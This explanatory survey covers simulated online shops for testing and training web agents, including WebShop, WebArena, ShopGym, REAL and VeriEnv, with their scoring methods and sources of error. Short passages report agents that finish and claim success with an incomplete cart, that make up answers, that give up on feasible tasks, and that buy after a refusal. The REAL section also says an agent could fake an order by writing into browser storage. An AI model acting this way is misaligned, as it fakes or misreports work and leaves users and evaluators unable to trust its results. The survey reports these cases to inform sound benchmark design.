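# Simulated online shops for testing web agents, and the risks of building them from real ones

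## What a simulated shop is, and why live shops make poor tests

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a person's instructions. An agent asked for a rain jacket under $80, for example, opens a store, searches, filters, compares and puts a jacket in the cart. A simulated shop is an imitation online store built for testing or training such agents. It has product pages, a search box, filters and a cart, but no real sales. Researchers also test agents in live shops, which are real stores open to customers, but the results are hard to repeat, and the agent's actions can affect the store and its customers.

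### How a web agent works

A typical agent consists of a large language model and a surrounding program, the harness, which shows the model the current page and carries out the action the model picks. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated websites, can present a page as HTML source, a screenshot or an accessibility tree. The HTML source is the most complete and usually much the longest. The real web pages recorded for *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had an average of 1,135 elements. A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it. The accessibility tree is a structured text version of the page, made for screen readers. It drops most of the code and lists each useful element with its role (link, button, text box), its text and its properties.

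In WebArena each element also has a number. A button might appear as "[1582] Add to Cart", and the agent presses it with the command "click [1582]", so it doesn't have to guess coordinates. For agents that work from screenshots, *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) draws a numbered box around each clickable item before the model sees the image. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepShop* that agents reading only HTML missed product colours, while agents relying on screenshots confused neighbouring buttons and overlooked small filter and sorting controls.

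Agents in these shops can do roughly what a person can do with a mouse and keyboard. *ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project of Shopify and North Carolina State University, generates simulated shops from live ones. It gives one of its agents 20 actions, including clicking, typing, scrolling, choosing from a drop-down list, dragging an item, going back, opening a tab and going to a web address. A missing action can prevent an agent from using part of a site. Lyu and colleagues describe an agent that could not filter by price because the site used a slider and the agent could not drag it.

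At each step of a run, or episode, the agent receives the current page and its notes from earlier steps, reasons about what to do, takes one action and writes down anything it will need later. In this ShopGym set-up, the episode ends when the agent sends a final message to the user, declares the task impossible or reaches 30 steps. Running out of steps counts as failure. A second ShopGym harness, internal to the project, adds a screenshot to the text and allows 40 steps or 850 seconds.

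### The four parts of a test task

Savadikar and colleagues define a task as T = (E, s₀, p, V). E is the environment, here a shop, and s₀ is the shop's state when the run begins. The instruction, p, is written in ordinary language. V is the success check, which takes the agent's trajectory (the record of its steps) and returns either success or failure.

One ShopGym task concerns a chef's knife. E is a simulated cookware shop with an invented brand and products. The starting state, s₀, is a fresh browser session at a fixed page of the shop with an empty cart. The empty cart matters because a knife left over from an earlier run could make a failed attempt look like a success.

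The instruction p describes a shopper who wants a new chef's knife on a budget. It tells the agent to open the Knives collection, filter by colour if the shop allows it or else sort by price from low to high, and pick any chef's knife. The agent then has to open the knife's page, choose a handle colour, add the knife to the cart and end the session without clicking a checkout button. The budget has little effect on the task, because the instruction sets no price limit and allows any chef's knife. An agent that filtered by colour and chose the most expensive one would still have followed the instruction. Savadikar and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are concrete in this way and do not yet cover vaguer preferences, such as a preference for quality, which several different purchases might satisfy.

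For V, the task file holds two criteria: the agent should visit an address containing "/collections/knives", and it should put an item in the cart after filtering or sorting. A judge, the language model GPT-5, reads the instruction, the criteria, the agent's log and the list of addresses visited, and decides whether the agent succeeded. Fixed rules can overrule the judge. A run fails if the agent never ended the session itself, even if the right knife is in the cart. In the harness that uses only the accessibility tree, a run also fails if the required address is missing from the list. An agent there that typed "chef's knife" into the search box and added a suitable one to the cart would fail because it skipped the Knives collection. When the team ran GPT-5 on three live shops and on close copies of them, a missing address was the most common fault, behind about 40% of the failures on both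 the live shops and the copies, so the success rate partly measures how closely an agent keeps to a prescribed route.

Every ShopGym shopping task must stop at the cart, so the team can run the same tasks on live shops without buying anything. On a live shop, the tester still writes p, but the merchant controls E and can change it at any moment, nobody outside the company can restore s₀, and V has to work from what appears on the screen.

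### Recorded pages, live sites and simulated sites

The oldest way around this problem is to test agents on recorded web pages. For Mind2Web, Deng and colleagues paid workers to carry out tasks on 137 real websites, in shopping, travel and other fields, and saved every page along the way. The collection holds 2,350 tasks. At each step, the agent receives the task, the saved page and the actions so far, and has to predict which element the worker used next and which operation they performed on it. The saved pages never change, and the agent cannot do any damage.

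An agent tested on a recording also cannot explore. Suppose the worker who made the recording filtered by colour and then sorted by price. An agent that sorts first would reach the same products on a real site, but its step is marked wrong because it doesn't match the recording. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared results on the same 40 tasks on recorded pages and on the live web. On the recordings, a model trained on Mind2Web got 44.3% of steps right and GPT-4 got 28.4%. On the live sites, GPT-4 did better, reaching 41.1% of the necessary milestones while the trained model reached 25.5%. Steps and milestones are different measures, so only the rankings can be compared, and 40 tasks is a small sample. Still, the reversal suggests that recordings are a poor guide to which agent to use on live sites.

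Live tests run the agent on real sites instead of recordings. One by He and colleagues has 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, assembled Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 sites. Of these tests, only DeepShop is devoted to shopping. To build it, Lyu and colleagues took 50 shopping requests from earlier live tests and had a language model vary and lengthen them with product attributes, filters and sorting preferences. They then selected 150, spread evenly over books, electronics, home goods, fashion and sports. Web agents did much worse on the longer requests, with average success falling from 28.5% on the easy requests to 17% on the medium ones and about 10% on the hard ones.

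Scores like these date quickly. On Online-Mind2Web, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists a top score of 42.3%, from the SeeAct harness running GPT-5, at a cost of $171. The runner-up scored 40.0% and cost $1,577. Both results are for 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

A simulated site is a middle option between a recording and the live web. The agent can take any route, as on a real site, but the tester controls the server. The tester can therefore reset the site before each run and inspect its data to see what happened. If the task is to place an order, for example, WebArena can check whether the order exists in the shop's data. On a live shop the tester has no such access and usually relies on a person or a language model to judge the run from screenshots. In DeepShop, the language model's judgment of overall success matched a human's 86% of the time.

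### Live shops change

Merchants add and drop products, change prices, reorganise collections and redesign pages, and any of these changes can break a task. One WebVoyager example asks what a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4 costs on Amazon. The agent answered $30.99, which is correct only until Amazon changes the price. WebVoyager classifies only 22.3% of its tasks as having answers stable enough to list in full, even in the short term. The rest are open-ended, have too many acceptable answers or depend on current information.

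In the best-known measurement of this decay, *WebCanvas*, Pan and colleagues tried 780 Mind2Web tasks on the live sites about a year after Mind2Web's release and found that 96 of them, or 12%, had expired completely. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, cite this figure as a reason to generate test sites artificially. The figure probably understates the decay, because Pan and colleagues had already excluded every task that mentioned a specific date or time, and those tasks are the most certain to go stale.

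Xue and colleagues repeated the exercise about a year later with 650 Mind2Web tasks and put the share at 47%. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 12%, because Xue and colleagues also counted tasks whose recorded solution no longer matched the site, even where an agent might still reach the goal another way. Together, the two results show that a fixed list of live tasks becomes partly outdated within a year or two. They don't establish how fast this would happen to a list of shopping tasks, because neither sample consists only of shops.

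Maintenance helps keep live tests usable. Pan and colleagues replay their recorded solutions on a schedule to catch tasks that have stopped working. In three months they repaired 18 of the 542 tasks in their live collection, and each repair took around half the human effort of the original annotation. At that pace, about 13% of the collection would need repair each year. Xue and colleagues promise to replace tasks that no longer work with new ones of similar difficulty, but this means that agents tested in different years face somewhat different tasks on somewhat different sites.

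### Different visitors see different pages

A live shop can vary between two visits in the same minute. Many online stores run A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to different visitors to learn which sells more. If one agent sees a prominent filter bar and its rival has to find the filters in a menu, the difference in their scores may come from the page rather than the agents, and the tester may never notice. Savadikar and colleagues list this among their reasons for moving away from live shops, but they do not measure how often it happens or how much it changes scores.

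There is better evidence that results depend on where the visit comes from. Pan and colleagues found that they changed with the browser, the operating system and the location of the agent's internet connection. They advise keeping the set-up constant, preferably with servers in the United States. Repeating each run also helps. Savadikar and colleagues run every task three times in their internal harness, partly to average out variation in the storefront's behaviour. Repetition cannot fully separate the shop's variation from the agent's, because a language model may also act differently on two identical pages.

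### Sites turn agents away

The most familiar defence websites use against automated visitors is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. In one study, He and colleagues left out sites that required a CAPTCHA or a login, and told their agent to look elsewhere if it met a CAPTCHA, out of respect for the site's rules. Xue and colleagues likewise dropped tasks on sites with strong bot protection when they built Online-Mind2Web.

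Screening out the most heavily protected sites did not keep all of Online-Mind2Web usable. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes VeriEnv, a system that has an AI rebuild real websites for training agents. When the researchers went to test their trained agents on Online-Mind2Web, they cut the test from 300 tasks to 220 because some of the sites blocked web agents. They dropped more than a quarter of the tasks less than a year after the collection was published.

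The number is limited evidence because Chae and colleagues do not name the sites or describe the blocks, and a site that blocks one laboratory may admit another. Each team may therefore end up with its own reduced version of the test, which makes results harder to compare. This has in effect already happened, since Chae and colleagues print their own scores, from 220 tasks, in the same table as scores that Xue and colleagues obtained on all 300. If the blocked sites were harder or easier than average, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

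Blocking also biases live tests towards shops that tolerate agents or fail to detect them, because shops with strict defences drop out of the sample.

### Purchases have real effects

When an agent completes a checkout on a live shop, it spends somebody's money and triggers a delivery. Yuan and colleagues single out confirming a purchase as an irreversible step that calls for planning beforehand. A test should let agents make mistakes, but on a live shop someone has to cancel, return or pay for each mistaken order. Testing one agent on 300 buying tasks, with three runs each, would produce up to 900 orders. Training needs many more attempts than testing, and an untrained agent makes more errors.

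Live shopping tests therefore tend to stop before the purchase. DeepShop scores whether the agent found a product that meets the required attributes, filters and sorting, and ShopGym stops at the cart. This protects the merchant but leaves the riskiest part of shopping untested. An agent can also do harm without buying anything. Chae and colleagues warn that an agent exploring a real site may interfere with other users, send spam, accidentally alter data or break the site's policies.

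### The case for testing on live sites

He and colleagues knew about most of these problems and chose live sites anyway. Floating advertisements, pop-up windows and constant updates make testing awkward, but a customer's agent will meet them too, and the researchers think a good agent should cope with them. Yuan and colleagues, who build simulated sites, agree that the usual controlled environments are too "clean", without pop-ups, cookie notices or network delays, and argue that tests on them overstate how robust an agent is. Xue and colleagues also object that simulated collections contain few sites, because fully copying a modern website takes so much work, whereas Online-Mind2Web covers 136.

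Using real websites does not guarantee a good test. Developers of several agents had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, which runs on live sites. One of those agents, Browser Use, completed 30% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, another live test, when Xue and colleagues had people check the results. The gap came largely from WebVoyager's easy tasks and lenient automatic judging. A simple program that ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web.

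But some questions can only be answered by testing on a live shop. Savadikar and colleagues list what their simulated shops leave out: stock that runs out, personalised pages, A/B tests, outside services plugged into the site, and varying delays. They treat a high score in ShopGym as evidence of ability under stable conditions, not as a guarantee of success in a live store. Simulations can include some disturbances, and the WebForge system of Yuan and colleagues adds pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and slow loading to the sites it generates. On a live site, an agent may also meet problems that no test designer planned, such as a redesigned menu, a broken plug-in or a new kind of bot check.

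## Shops built by hand and filled with real product data

The oldest way to make a simulated shop is to build it by hand. Researchers write the shop's software themselves, or install a package that real merchants use, and fill the shop with listings from real sellers. The agent sees the kind of long titles and puzzling option names found in a live shop, but the catalogue stays the same between runs.

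### WebShop

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for later shops with *WebShop*. They used a commercial scraping service to copy listings for 1,181,436 products from Amazon, in fashion, make-up, electronics, furniture and food, and built a small shop to display them. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write 12,087 shopping instructions at 15 cents each, or about $1,800 in total. For each instruction, a worker saw one product and wrote a request for it without copying the whole title.

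The shop has four types of page: a search page, a results page, an item page and an item-detail page. An agent has only two kinds of action. It types a query on the search page, and on every other page it chooses a button, such as a product's title, a colour, "next page" or "back to search". Choosing "Buy" ends the episode at once, so there is no cart, address form or payment.

The search engine ranks products by the words they share with the query and shows the first 50. When Yao and colleagues used the full text of an instruction as the query, the product it described was missing from those 50 more than half the time. An agent therefore has to write its own shorter query, and often a second one.

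### How WebShop scores a purchase

Each product carries hidden attributes, such as "waterproof", which the agent never sees. To make them, Yao and colleagues extracted characteristic two-word phrases from the titles and descriptions and removed the useless ones by hand, which left 670. When the agent buys something, a program compares the purchase with the instruction and gives a reward, r, between 0 and 1. In simplified notation:

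r = t × (a + o + p) / (A + O + 1)

- A is the number of attributes the instruction asks for, and a is how many of them the purchased product has.
- O is the number of options the instruction specifies, such as a colour or size, and o is how many of them the agent selected.
- p is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it is not. The 1 in the denominator stands for this price requirement.
- t is a factor between 0 and 1 that lowers the reward for the wrong type of product.

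One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for less than $90. It contains two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Suppose the agent buys waterproof sneakers for $80 and selects black and blue, but the soles are hard. Then a = 1, o = 1, p = 1 and t = 1, and the reward is 3/4, or 0.75. If the agent also doesn't select the colour, o is 0 and the reward is 0.5.

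The factor t is there because very different products can share attributes. Butter and plant-based meat may both be "cruelty-free", free of genetically modified ingredients and available in packs of two. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later shop that reuses this calculation, sets t to 1 if the two products share an initial search query, at least two category levels or more than a fifth of their title keywords. Otherwise t is 0.5, falling to 0.1 if the titles have little in common and to 0 if they have nothing in common. The formula printed in WebShop's appendix gives 0.5 to products that match on both category and title. This is probably a misprint, since it would penalise the best matches.

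An attempt succeeds only if it earns a reward of exactly 1, but any product that meets the request can earn it. The average reward also counts partial rewards, so it can be much higher than the success rate. A simple program that searched for the instruction's text and bought the first result, without selecting any options, averaged 45.6 points out of 100 but succeeded only 9.6% of the time.

The formula can also be too strict, because it may not count a synonym as a match. If the instruction includes "lightweight" and the product's description uses "easy carry" instead, the agent can lose the point. When Yao and colleagues rescored a sample of skilled workers' purchases by hand, the average score rose from 81.5 to 89.9. This partly explains why those workers succeeded on only 59.6% of the test instructions. The best agent of 2022, which used small language models that are now obsolete, succeeded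 on 29%. Yao and colleagues also tried their agents on Amazon and eBay, with broadly similar results.

### WebArena's shop

Zhou and colleagues built the shop in WebArena on Adobe Magento, an existing open-source e-commerce platform, instead of writing their own software. It therefore has the usual features of an online store, including customer accounts, a cart, a wish list and an order history. They imported about 90,000 products in more than 300 categories, with their prices, options, images and reviews. Some of the data came from WebShop, so the two shops share some Amazon listings and any bias in them, such as a tilt towards products sold in the United States.

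The agent starts each run logged in as an invented customer who has placed more than 35 orders over two years. This order history allows tasks that WebShop cannot offer, such as finding out when the customer last bought shampoo. WebArena also includes a second Magento site, the administration panel of an online store, where the agent acts as the shop's owner and can edit products or delete reviews.

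Some tasks are deliberately impossible. One asks for the shop's telephone number, which the site does not give, so the agent should report that it cannot find the number. Such tasks penalise agents that make up an answer, but they can also encourage agents to give up. In 2023, when the researchers instructed a GPT-4 agent to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks.

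For tasks that ask a question, the scoring program compares the agent's answer with a reference. Depending on the task, the answer must match exactly, contain certain words, or have the same meaning as judged by a language model. For tasks that change something, a program inspects the site's data or pages afterwards. Across all of WebArena's sites, not just the shop, the best GPT-4 agent of 2023 completed 14.41% of the 812 tasks, while people completed 78.24% of a sample.

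El Hattami and colleagues released a corrected version, WebArena-Verified, in 2025. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) says it keeps the original setting but has audited tasks and reference answers, and its scoring programs always score the same run the same way. According to *Environment Maps* (2026), scoring in the original style wrongly passed some runs, including ones in which the agent made things up. Some older WebArena scores may therefore be slightly too high.

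Researchers still use both shops. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used WebShop, WebArena-Verified and two other test environments to study whether agents can learn from their own failed attempts. The agents got better at the tasks they had failed, but rarely at new ones.

### Vouchers, several shops and conversation

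In WebShop and WebArena, the agent shops at a single store, and the customer states the whole request at the start. Three newer designs add features of real shopping that these two leave out. *ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adds vouchers and budgets. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) has four shops, so the agent must compare their offers. ShopSimulator adds a customer who begins with a vague wish, so the agent must ask for details.

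All three use real products. ShoppingBench has about 2.7 million from Lazada, an online marketplace in Southeast Asia. ShopSimulator has more than 1.3 million from a June 2025 snapshot of Taobao, the largest Chinese shopping platform. Its builders work for Alibaba, which owns Taobao, and collected the data with Taobao's permission. They run their experiments on a subset of about 24,000 products, with about 120 similar items in each of the smallest categories, so that an agent can't succeed just by finding the right category.

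WebMall is far smaller, with 4,421 offers, but they come from hundreds of different shops. Peeters and colleagues took them from the October 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many shops label the title, price and description in their pages' code for search engines, and the researchers collected offers with these labels. They removed duplicates, kept the English offers and used manufacturers' product numbers to match listings of the same item with different titles. They then chose electronics by hand and spread them over WebMall's four shops. An agent looking for the cheapest graphics card therefore has to notice that two differently worded listings are for the same card.

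The requests and the customers are largely invented. In ShoppingBench, GPT-4.1 wrote the instructions from real product details, and the researchers made up the voucher rules. Generating instructions automatically takes little effort but can introduce errors. One instruction asks for a textbook on the subject that the mathematician Kunihiko Kodaira studied when he entered Kyoto Imperial University in 1922, but Kodaira was born in 1915. The reference answer is physics, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues cite an agent's choice of a mathematics book as an example of a knowledge error.

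For ShopSimulator, people wrote the instructions without using words from the product's title and checked that no similar product would also fit. People also revised 4,726 customer profiles drafted by a language model, which include details such as age, spending level and favourite brands. Another model plays the customer in conversation. For WebMall, experts wrote and cross-checked all 91 tasks.

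### What the agent does in each

In WebMall, the agent uses ordinary web pages. Each shop runs on WooCommerce, a common e-commerce package, with its own visual template and category menu. The agent can search, browse, fill a cart and complete a checkout with delivery and billing details. For search tasks, it uses a separate page to submit the URLs of the offers it found.

ShopSimulator keeps WebShop's text pages and its search and click actions, and also lets the agent ask the customer questions. Wang, Wu and colleagues instruct the model playing the customer not to volunteer details and to refuse a purchase until the agent has learned every requirement.

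In ShoppingBench, the agent calls six software tools instead of using web pages. The tools search for products, show a product's details, calculate discounts, search the web, recommend products and end the session. This tests whether an agent can plan a purchase, but not whether it can operate a shop's menus and buttons. The web search tool uses the live internet, so its results can change between runs. Without it, GPT-4.1's success rate on tasks that need outside knowledge fell from 62% to 50%.

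### Three ways to score success

Wang, Xiao and colleagues score each recommended product by the share of requirements it meets. The requirements are a title similar to the target product's, a price in the right range and each of the target's listed features. If a recommendation meets the title and price requirements but has only three of the target's four features, it scores (1 + 1 + 3) / (2 + 4), or about 0.83, and the task fails because only a full score counts as success. In a task with several products, every product must match. Voucher tasks also require the total to stay within the budget. The agent is supposed to find the best combination, but the success measure gives no extra credit for a cheaper basket.

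A later test, *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), allows more freedom in such tasks. Its builders start from a hidden basket that satisfies the budget and coupon rules, so a solution always exists, and then write an open-ended request. Alongside fixed checks, language models judge the agent's basket, and their verdicts agree with expert-reviewed human judgments about 97% of the time.

Peeters and colleagues count a WebMall task as complete only if the agent submits every correct offer and no wrong ones. Suppose the four shops hold five offers for a processor and the agent submits four of them. Its precision is 100% because every offer it submitted is correct, and its recall is 80% because it missed one of the five, but the task counts as incomplete.

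ShopSimulator has both WebShop's formula and a stricter one, which multiplies the parts instead of adding them:

r = t × (a / A) × (o / O) × p

For the waterproof sneakers with hard soles, WebShop's formula gives 0.75 and the strict formula gives 1 × 1/2 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. If the agent also forgets the colour, WebShop's formula still gives 0.5, but the strict one gives 0. The difference matters most in training, where an agent learns to do whatever earns reward. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with each formula. Training with the strict one led to a higher average reward in all four of their settings. It also led to more complete successes in three settings and practically the same number in the fourth.

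### Recent scores

The table shows only complete successes. The WebMall figures are the best of four set-ups with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. The other figures are for 2025 models, so current agents would probably score higher on all three.

| Shop and model | Kind of task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| WebMall, GPT-5.4 | Find all offers for a precise request | 69% |
| | Find all offers for a vague request, or substitutes | 64% |
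| | Find the cheapest offer | 63% |
| | Fill a cart or check out | 100% |
| | Find the cheapest offer and buy it | 75% |
| ShoppingBench, GPT-4.1 | Find one product | 60% |
| | Find a product using outside knowledge | 62% |
| | Find several products in one store | 46% |
| | Use vouchers within a budget | 30% |
| ShopSimulator, GPT-5 | Full request at the start | 41% |
| | Request plus customer profile | 36% |
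| | Conversation | 29% |
| | Conversation plus customer profile | 24% |

Rows for different shops can't be compared, because the tasks and scoring differ. WebMall's task groups are also small. Only eight tasks combine finding the cheapest offer with buying it, so one more success would raise that group's score by 12.5 points.

GPT-5.4 completed every cart and checkout task in WebMall as long as it could read the accessibility tree, so its failures came mainly from finding and comparing offers. In the failed ShoppingBench runs that Wang, Xiao and colleagues examined, the most common fault was a missing or mismatched product detail. One customer wanted sandals in a colour called "twist", and the agent recommended a black pair as the nearest neutral alternative. In ShopSimulator, GPT-5 averaged 59 out of 100 under WebShop's formula but succeeded completely in only 33% of episodes, so it often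 bought a product close to the right one.

Agents also bought hastily in ShopSimulator's conversations. Wang, Wu and colleagues examined the failed runs of another model, Claude Sonnet 4, and attributed nearly 80% of its errors at the moment of purchase to buying without confirming the details, or after the customer had refused. The researchers' own instructions may have contributed to this apparent haste. They forbid the agent to buy after a refusal, but they also require it to buy the most suitable product before the conversation runs out, without confirmation if necessary.

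Training inside these shops can raise scores a great deal. Wang, Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, first on successful runs by GPT-4.1 and then through trial and error with rewards. Its success rate in ShoppingBench rose from 18% to 48.7%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 48.2%. The training and test tasks use the same catalogue and six tools, so the gain may not carry over to a different shop.

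### The work of adding another shop

Adding products to an existing shop is easy, but adding variety is harder. WebShop's million products all appear in the same four page types, and another million would not give an agent a new kind of filter or a returns policy to read. WebShop and WebArena's shop have one store layout each, and WebMall has four, all for electronics. ShopSimulator reuses WebShop's text format, and ShoppingBench has no layout. An agent that does well in all five has still seen very few of the ways real shops arrange their menus, filters and policies.

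Each additional shop also requires manual work. For WebMall, Peeters and colleagues selected the offers and designed four category menus by hand, then refined the tasks over repeated trials with agents and people. For WebArena, two people worked out the answer to each question and a third settled disagreements, while researchers with programming experience wrote the checks for the other tasks. A new catalogue would mean repeating much of this work, because the answers depend on which products are in the shop.

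Savadikar and colleagues regard building shops by hand as the main obstacle to better shopping tests, because it is expensive and covers only a narrow range of layouts, catalogues and policies. They instead have AI agents explore a live shop and write the code for a new one, for about $60 per shop.

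## Replicas of named websites

A replica is a simulated site that copies the layout and behaviour of one named website, with or without its name and logo. Its content is usually invented. WebShop and the shop in WebArena contain real Amazon listings, but they aren't replicas because their pages don't work like Amazon's. An agent that has mastered them still has to learn, for example, where Amazon puts its filters.

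Builders want replicas mainly for training. The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents*, a New York Times report from late 2025, says that an AI system that learns to use a copy of United Airlines' site can use the real site too. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed. Div Garg, whose company AGI builds replicas, wants to run thousands of agents on a site at once and expects a real site to block them.

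### REAL

*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) contains 11 replicas of websites and 112 tasks. Omnizon imitates Amazon and lets an agent search for products, fill a cart and check out. Staynb imitates Airbnb, and DashDish imitates the food-delivery service DoorDash. FlyUnified imitates United Airlines, whose logo the company AGI removed after a complaint. The other seven replicas cover email, calendars, restaurant bookings, rides, property, freelance work and professional networking, so Omnizon is the only general shop.

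The developers built the sites with React and Next.js, two common tools for interactive websites, and put them on a public hosting service. Anyone can open Omnizon in a browser, whereas a WebArena user has to install and run the shop first. Prices, stock and dates never change. The agent starts logged in and faces no CAPTCHAs. Testers can also simulate problems, such as slow responses or, on the ride-booking site, a failed search for a driver.

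REAL keeps carts and orders in localStorage, a data store inside the visitor's browser, whereas an ordinary shop keeps them on its server. Two agents in separate browsers can therefore use Omnizon at the same time without changing each other's carts. Visiting a special address on the site clears the data.

The same data is also used for scoring. If the task is to buy an item and report the final cost, a program compares the browser data from before and after the run with a list of expected changes, all of which must match exactly. A language model then judges the agent's written answer against a rubric for that task, and the agent must pass both checks. Tasks that only require changes use just the data check, and those that only require an answer use just the language model's judgment.

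The data check catches failed runs that the agent treats as successes. In one Omnizon run, an agent had to put two items in the cart. It added one, clicked the wrong button for the other, then checked out and finished as if the task were complete.

But REAL lets testers give an agent a low-level connection to the browser, through which it can run any code on the page. Because REAL keeps the evidence of an order in the browser, such an agent could in principle write the expected order straight into the browser's data without shopping.

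### Scores on REAL

In the first tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode was the best model and completed 41.07% of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 38.39% and GPT-4o 14.29%. In the conference version of the paper, Garg, Caples and colleagues added results for Anthropic's computer-use agent, which completed 42.90%, and for a group of people, who completed 96.42%. The people had three minutes per task and no advance knowledge of the sites.

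These scores are now out of date. More recently, *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 91 REAL tasks. It completed 24.2% of them, and 34.1% after training on runs from other replicas. The study used its own harness and left out tasks with technical failures, so its results are only roughly comparable with the 2025 scores. Still, if a model this small now comes close to the best scores of 2025, the leading models of late 2026 would probably score well above 41%.

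### How VeriEnv builds a replica

Eleven sites is a small number for training. VeriEnv, the system by Chae and colleagues, uses a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software) to do the programming. The agent is GPT-5.2, working through the programming tool Cursor.

The coding agent starts from one screenshot of the home page and several of other pages. Chae and colleagues took these from the Mind2Web collection, so VeriEnv does not have to visit the live site. However, the copy shows the site as it looked some years ago. The screenshots of CVS, an American pharmacy chain, include a long page about home Covid tests, for example.

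The agent first writes a description of what it sees. It then writes the pages, the server program behind them and a database, following instructions to make the result "functionally and visually identical" to the screenshots. Because a screenshot doesn't show what happens after a click, the agent has to guess much of the site's behaviour. It also writes a script to start the site, another to reset it, and an SDK, a set of commands that lets other programs query the site's data directly.

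Next, the agent opens its own site in an automated browser, clicks through the pages and compares them with the screenshots. On the CVS copy, it reported that the home page lacked several promotional sections, the Covid page was missing most of its text and the mobile version had the wrong menus. It then repaired the faults it had found, including one that would have ruined many shopping tasks. The site did not keep customers logged in, so the order history always asked them to sign in again.

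Finally, a language model writes about 50 tasks for each site, each with a short program that uses the SDK to confirm that the task is possible and find the answer. One task on the CVS copy is to sort products by price from low to high and report the first one in stock. The program finds "Dudley Group Vitamin C Gummies" at $9.99, and the judge, also a program, checks that the agent's reply contains both the name and the price. The SDK leaves out payments, which limits how well these programs can cover the checkout process.

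Much of the content on VeriEnv's copied sites is filler. On the copy of the recipe site Epicurious, a gluten-free cinnamon crumb cake is listed as Korean food. On the copy of IGN, a video-game site, the first item on the deals page is called "Outside goal official defense". An agent can practise sorting and clicking on such pages, but it won't learn to interpret a real seller's listing. WebShop, by contrast, has real listings in an invented layout.

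### VeriEnv's results and its site counts

Chae and colleagues report 149 replica sites with 7,400 tasks. Building a site takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average, including repairs and creating the tasks. Small models trained in the replicas improved on other tests.

The paper's site counts do not fully agree. Its failure analysis starts with 136 candidate sites, of which 39 failed, leaving 97, which matches the number used in the training experiments. But the paper's total of 149 finished sites is larger than the number of candidates, and Chae and colleagues do not explain the difference. They drew on two lists of websites, and the failure analysis may cover only Online-Mind2Web, which has exactly 136 sites, but this is a guess. The figure of 97 is safer for sites that passed the filtering, while 149 and 7,400 are the paper's totals for the whole collection.

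The failure of 39 of the 136 sites (29%) also raises the price of each usable site. If a failed site costs as much as a successful one, each usable site costs about $5, which is still very cheap. The most common failures were basic ones, in which the coding agent had not written a working start-up script or the task writing had failed. Some sites that started had faults because more than 100 sites shared one server and competed for the same connections. Running each site in its own container would avoid this.

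Four graduate students rated a sample of 30 site-and-task pairs, with two students on each:

| What the students checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Navigation and forms work | 100% |
| Login works | 95% |
| Sign-up works | 94% |
| Filters work | 88% |
| Search works | 81% |
| Appearance, from 1 to 5 | 4.7 |
| Task is possible on the site | 90% |
| Judge decides correctly | 76% |

Search and filters, which shoppers use constantly, were the least reliable functions. Most of the judge's errors came from a fault in resetting the sites. The score of 4.7 for appearance is weak evidence that the copies resembled their originals. The rating form asked students whether a site resembled a real website and had few visible flaws, but did not require them to compare it with the original, so a polished site that looked nothing like CVS could have earned a 5.

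### Exploring the live site and checking the copy separately

In VeriEnv, the same coding agent builds the site and checks it for faults. WebAnything, by Xie and colleagues, separates the two jobs. One AI agent explores the live site and records its structure, its images and how each page looks before and after an action, such as opening a menu. It then builds the copy. A separate verifier, which cannot edit the code, tests the copy against the records. The builder fixes any mistakes the records reveal. If the records don't show what the real site does, the system goes back to the live site to check.

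The separate check finds more faults than the builder's own. Of 229 pairs of reports, the builder passed its own work in 219, but the verifier documented discrepancies in 39. Xie and colleagues have built 244 sites this way. The recorded model charges average $2.63 per site, excluding some model calls and all other running costs.

In a comparison on five sites, WebAnything's copies passed 29 of 33 function tests and VeriEnv's passed 21. This is modest evidence that WebAnything makes better copies, because Xie and colleagues selected the copies from their own collection, WebAnything had newer models to work with, and VeriEnv's copy of LinkedIn did better than theirs.

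However, a live site can block attempts to explore it, and 15 of 85 construction records list the source site as blocked. VeriEnv avoids this problem by working from old screenshots.

Xie and colleagues also compared WebAnything with WebHarbor, a set of replicas that people build with the help of coding agents. Three annotators, who did not know which copy was which, judged WebAnything's page closer to the original in 12 of 14 cases and called the other two ties. But WebHarbor's sites passed 23 of 30 function tests and WebAnything's passed 19, so a score for appearance cannot replace a test of whether the site works.

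### Sites without a particular original

Some generators create new sites instead of copying live ones. WebForge, by Yuan and colleagues, starts from a subject area, such as consumer transactions, and a difficulty level. A planning agent invents a task and a website for it. A second agent builds the site, a third repairs it and adds disturbances such as pop-ups, and a fourth follows the planned solution in a real browser to confirm that the task can be solved within 50 actions. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed. The finished site is a set of files that a tester can open without a server.

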